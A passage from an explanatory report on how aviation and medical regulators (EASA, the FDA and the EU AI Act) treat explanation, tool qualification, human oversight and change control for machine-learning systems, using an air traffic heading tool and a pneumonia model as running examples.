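EASA suggests that such an explanation might include the goal of the proposal, the assumptions behind the training, how the system usually reasons, the circumstances it took into account, any trade-off between safety and cost, and its data sources. A reviewer could use all of this, but a controller with less than a minute could not read it. Under EXP-13, the amount of detail should suit the task, the situation and the user's expertise.

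EASA's wording on trust is less satisfactory. It lists building users' trust among the reasons for giving them explanations, and EXP-13 takes into account "the general trust given to the system". A display designed to build trust may do so even when the tool doesn't deserve it. But EASA notes in the same paper that an explanation warning of a malfunction will not raise trust, and that explanations are only one of many influences on trust, alongside experience and training. It also regards learning assurance as a prerequisite and considers explanations "impractical" without confidence in the model's performance.

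Under EXP-09, records should allow investigators to reconstruct the system's inputs and outputs in the right order and see when the cooperation between system and user broke down. This may require voice recordings or images of the controller's workstation as well as the tool's outputs. If the tool proposed a correct turn and the controller misread it, a log of proposals alone would not explain the accident.

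European rules on designing equipment to account for human error are weaker for air traffic controllers than for pilots. Certification specifications for large aeroplanes require cockpit designers to limit crew errors and help the crew manage those that occur. EASA notes that the main European regulation on air traffic management contains no comparable requirements for equipment design. A provider must assess how a change affects people from a safety perspective, but EASA found no general human factors rule for air traffic management to which it could add requirements on AI.

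### What is in force

On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, its first regulatory proposal on AI. The proposal contains detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness for the aviation domains covered by the EU's AI Act, and EASA hopes to extend them to other domains later. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) describes it as the first of two stages, with three months for comments. The proposal is generic and does not yet specify which existing procedures an air traffic control company must change.

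EASA told Halldale that a second proposal would link the generic framework to existing aviation regulations (*Navigating the Runway*). It planned this proposal for 2026, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. EASA lists the regulations on air traffic management and on controllers' licences among those to be amended. It did not mention a second proposal when it summarised its recent work for other authorities in September 2026.

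Proposed Issue 3 of the Concept Paper, also a draft, came out on 3 June 2026, and EASA (2026) asked for comments by 12 August. It adds Level 3 systems, reinforcement learning, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge. Issue 2 does not cover reinforcement learning, so it offers no complete route for a learned agent like the one Project Bluebird has trained. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes another proposed change that would let a system qualify, within limits, for an assurance level one step lower if it demonstrably makes operations safer overall. Assessors would need good evidence of that benefit, because the lower level means less scrutiny of the model.

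Industry is writing a standard to go with these rules. A joint committee of EUROCAE, a European standards body, and its American counterpart SAE International has been working on AI since 2019. The standard, called both ED-324 and ARP6983, will cover the development and certification of aeronautical products that use machine learning. EUROCAE once aimed to publish it by the end of 2025. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025, but in the same month SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave the target as June 2026. In its annual report that June, EUROCAE (2026) still listed ED-324 as under development. EUROCAE's *WG-114* gives June 2027 as the target for a supporting report and another on reinforcement learning.

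Until the standard appears, applicants know what they have to show but not which methods an assessor will accept. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that no regulatory guidelines yet cover the tools and methods for meeting EASA's objectives. Applicants therefore have to agree their tools and methods with the authority case by case.

EASA's September 2026 summary names no machine-learning product that the agency has approved. Issue 2 includes worked examples, such as a camera system that guides landings and a model that predicts climb and descent rates, but EASA applied only part of the guidance to them and presents them as demonstrations. Machine-learning software could still reach a European control centre by another route. An air traffic service provider takes a change to its equipment and procedures through its own change process,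 and the competent authority approves the complete change. That approval might not appear in any list of certified AI products.

### Does explanation software need approval too?

Developers may want to use explanations as part of their evidence, but the software that produces them can contain faults. Aviation addresses this problem through tool qualification. Under ED-12C, a tool needs qualification if engineers use it to replace, reduce or automate a required step and nobody verifies its output. The effort required depends on what a fault could do. The rules are strictest for tools that generate aircraft code, because a fault could put an error into the aircraft. They are lighter for tools that only check other software, which can at worst miss an error, but can become stricter if the team uses the results to justify leaving out other checks.

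EASA applied the same principle to AI-based tools in September 2026. A tool may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its outputs. If nobody does and safety work depends on those outputs, EASA wants the tool qualified, and more strictly where the risk is greater. Most attribution programs contain no learned model, but the older rule in ED-12C has the same effect on them. An explanation program therefore needs qualification if its output serves as certification evidence and nobody checks it independently.

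Suppose the developers claim that the time of day does not affect the heading tool's turns. They produce attribution charts for 10,000 proposals, and the bar for time of day is tall in only 40. If they then change the time in all 10,000 cases and run the tool again, the new runs are the evidence, so the charts need no qualification. Somebody would still have to check the script that changes the times and counts the results, but it is a much simpler program than the one that produces the charts.

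If the team presents the charts alone, the charting program needs qualification. It also needs qualification in an intermediate case that a developer could easily overlook, in which the team reruns the 40 proposals with tall bars, finds a harmless cause for each, and accepts the other 9,960 because nothing looked wrong. The verification is not full because the team has not checked those 9,960 and would not notice if the program had missed a dependence on the time.

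Qualification shows that a program meets its own written requirements, but that would not settle whether the charts are good evidence. If the requirement is to calculate Shapley values correctly to three decimal places, the program can pass and still draw identical bars for two risk models that behave differently. It would be more useful to require the program to reveal dependence on the time in at least 95 of 100 models that other developers have deliberately trained to rely on it. No attribution method described earlier has that kind of evidence for a tool like this one.

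The display that controllers see during live work, by contrast, is part of the operational system, so the normal software rules apply to it directly. Rulemaking on tools is less advanced. In Issue 2, EASA postponed its link to ED-215, the tool qualification standard, to a later issue. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* shows AI-based tools as a separate strand of a work phase that runs until 2027.

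### When American medical software escapes review

In the United States, an explanation can help determine whether medical software is regulated at all. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which include much medical software, but in 2016 Congress excluded decision-support software that meets four conditions. The software must not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from a device such as a heart monitor. It must display or analyse medical information. It must support or advise a health professional rather than a patient. It must also let the professional independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that the developer does not intend the professional to rely primarily on them.

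A program might recommend an antibiotic for pneumonia based on the patient's age, allergies and kidney function, and display the guideline it followed. It probably falls outside device regulation, because a doctor can read the guideline, check the patient's details and reach the same recommendation without the program.

For the independent review, the FDA recommends giving the professional a plain-language account of the program's purpose, required inputs, logic or method, underlying data and validation results. The program should also point out missing or unusual information about the patient. These recommendations suit programs based on written rules better than neural networks. A doctor who learns that a network was trained on 200,000 records and did well in a validation study can judge the quality of the research but cannot retrace how the network reached a particular recommendation,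 and a list of 25 feature attributions would hardly help.

The FDA also treats software for time-critical decisions as a device, because the professional may not have time for an independent review. Its guidance mentions automation bias, the tendency to give too much weight to advice from a machine. A program that warns that a patient could develop sepsis in the next few minutes would therefore need FDA review even if it displayed its reasons.

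The FDA revised the guidance in January 2026. In the 2022 version, it expected exempt software to offer a choice of recommendations. It now does not intend to enforce the device rules on software that gives a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions. A list was probably never much protection, since the radiologists who saw GPT-4's ranked diagnoses did not do significantly better than those without advice.

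Image-analysis software cannot qualify for the exclusion, however well it explains its output. A model that looks for pneumonia in an X-ray is a device even if it highlights exactly the pixels it used and the radiologist can see that they show an infection. The legal distinction does not match how easy a recommendation is to check, because a radiologist can re-read an X-ray more easily than a physician can recalculate a prediction from 25 measurements. However, the FDA therefore oversees most of the models for which developers make heat maps, which seems sensible because heat maps gave clinicians little protection against biased models in the trial by Jabbour and colleagues.

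A weakness of the exclusion is that the developer initially decides whether the software meets the conditions. The legal test is also only whether the professional can review the basis, not whether professionals do so in practice or detect errors when they try.

### What the FDA expects of a device

Manufacturers bring most AI-enabled medical devices to the American market by showing that each is substantially equivalent to an existing device. The FDA's public list of these devices had more than 1,200 entries by mid-2025, whereas aviation regulators have approved far fewer AI systems. Manufacturers must supply evidence of performance, but no general rule requires a device to explain each output.

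In June 2024, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, a set of non-binding guiding principles. They define transparency as how clearly a manufacturer communicates appropriate information about a device, including its intended use, development, performance and, "when available", its logic. A device can therefore meet this definition even if nobody can state its logic.

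The principles recommend that manufacturers use human-centred design to work out who needs information about a model, including patients and hospital buyers as well as clinicians, and when each of them needs it. For example, a hospital deciding whether to buy a pneumonia model needs results for patients like its own. A radiologist needs to know, when reading an X-ray, that the model was developed without X-rays of children. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA also suggested that manufacturers publish a model card, a short summary of a model's data, performance and limits.

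### Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for high-risk AI systems in every sector. Article 13 requires providers to make the operation of these systems transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's purpose, its accuracy, the known circumstances that could create risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. They must also describe any features that help to explain the output. Article 13 does not prescribe feature attribution or any other explanation method.

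Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. A reject button alone does not meet the last requirement, because someone who no longer doubts the tool will not press it. But the article sets no test of whether overseers catch errors, so a lenient assessor might accept a warning about automation bias in the manual.

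The Act lists civil aviation among the sectors with their own safety laws, so Articles 13 and 14 do not apply directly to the heading tool. Article 108 instead amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that the European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it makes rules on AI safety components in fields such as airworthiness, air traffic management and drones. EASA wrote Notice 2025-07 for this purpose. Until the EU adopts such rules, a provider of the heading tool cannot breach Article 14, though EASA's proposals show what to expect.

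Under the EU AI Act as passed in 2024, Articles 13 and 14 apply directly to high-risk medical device software, unlike aviation software. Medical device software is generally high-risk when European device law requires an outside body to assess it. In December 2025, the Commission proposed moving medical devices to the list that includes aviation.

The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, had come into force on the 27th. The law postpones the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself, such as emergency patient triage, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

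The Act gives patients only a limited right to an explanation. Article 86 lets people affected by certain decisions ask the deployer what part the system played, but it covers only uses listed in the Act, not regulated products in general. A patient whom triage software gave low priority could invoke it after an adverse decision. A patient whose tumour was missed on a scan would normally have to rely on medical and data protection law.

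| Regime | What needs explaining | To whom | With what evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper Issue 2 (guidance) | The model's behaviour, its confidence and the reasons for its outputs | Developers, certifiers and investigators, and users from Level 1B | Learning assurance records, documented explanation methods, monitoring and recorded data |
| EASA Notice 2025-07 (proposal) | AI trustworthiness, in line with the AI Act's high-risk requirements | Depends on the final rules | Depends on the final rules |
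| US exclusion for decision support (law) | The basis of each recommendation | The health professional | No advance submission to the FDA |
| FDA review of devices (law, with guidance) | Intended use, performance and limits, with the logic "when available" | Users, patients and others, such as buyers | Performance tests, and tests with users where the risk calls for them |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 (law, duties postponed) | Capabilities, limits and how to interpret the output | Deployers and the people who oversee the system | Technical documentation and a conformity assessment |

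None of these regimes sets a minimum share of bad advice that users must catch with the help of an explanation. EXP-12 comes closest, because an assessor can ask for such a figure under it, but the assessor would have to choose the figure. The examination that Carvell and colleagues adapted for automated controllers does not supply one either, because it tested the agents on their own.

### Approving a model that keeps changing

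If controllers could retrain the heading tool themselves, as in interactive machine learning, the tool in use could differ from the one the assessor approved. Issue 2 avoids this problem by covering only models that are "frozen" at the time of approval. The developer can still retrain the tool every six months, but each new version is a change that needs its own evidence.

If a frozen tool proposes poor headings for a new type of aircraft, controllers may have to put up with them for months while the developers collect evidence for the correction. Continued learning has risks too, and Article 15 of the AI Act requires providers of systems that go on learning to reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later training. For example, a heading tool that learned from instructions it had itself proposed could steadily reinforce its own errors.

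In the United States, a medical device manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan in its original application. The plan describes future changes, sets out a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each version, and assesses the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, provided the device keeps its intended use. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to authorise these plans in 2022, and the agency issued final guidance on AI-enabled devices in December 2024.

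For the pneumonia model, a plan might let the manufacturer retrain on X-rays from new makes of scanner. Each new version would have to find at least 90 per cent of pneumonias in a hidden test set and do no worse than the approved version on bedside X-rays. If a version failed either test, hospitals would keep the old one. The plan could not let the manufacturer turn the model into a lung cancer detector, because that would be a new use.

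The details of the protocol decide how much protection it gives. Suppose it lets each version be one percentage point less accurate than the last. Ten updates could then cost ten points without breaking the rule, so every version should also be compared with the one the FDA originally reviewed. Chance is another problem. If a version that is really worse has a 5 per cent probability of passing by luck, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of 14 such versions passes is

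$$1 - 0.95^{14} \approx 0.51$$

The manufacturer therefore needs to limit the number of attempts or keep collecting new test cases. It also has to tell users what has changed, because a radiologist who has learned that the model misses small patches may keep compensating for that weakness after it has been fixed.

The AI Act has a similar provision for systems that keep learning. Changes that the provider determined in advance, documented and included in the first assessment do not count as a substantial modification, so they do not require a new assessment.

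Plans of this kind work less well if a model adapts to each user. The FDA's guidance allows for local versions, such as one per hospital, if the plan describes how they will differ. But if 300 controllers each train their own version of the heading tool, the assessor must assess 300 models, and few of them will have handled enough rare conflicts for a meaningful test. Controllers could no longer warn one another about the tool's mistakes, because each would be using a different version. A controller taking over a sector might also find its traffic arranged according to proposals that their own version would never have made.

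The developers could keep the model fixed and let controllers adjust only how the tool chooses among proposals that have already passed the geometric safety check. A controller who prefers height changes to turns could then see those first. If the tool offers three settings, the assessor can test all three before approval, along with handovers between controllers who use different settings.
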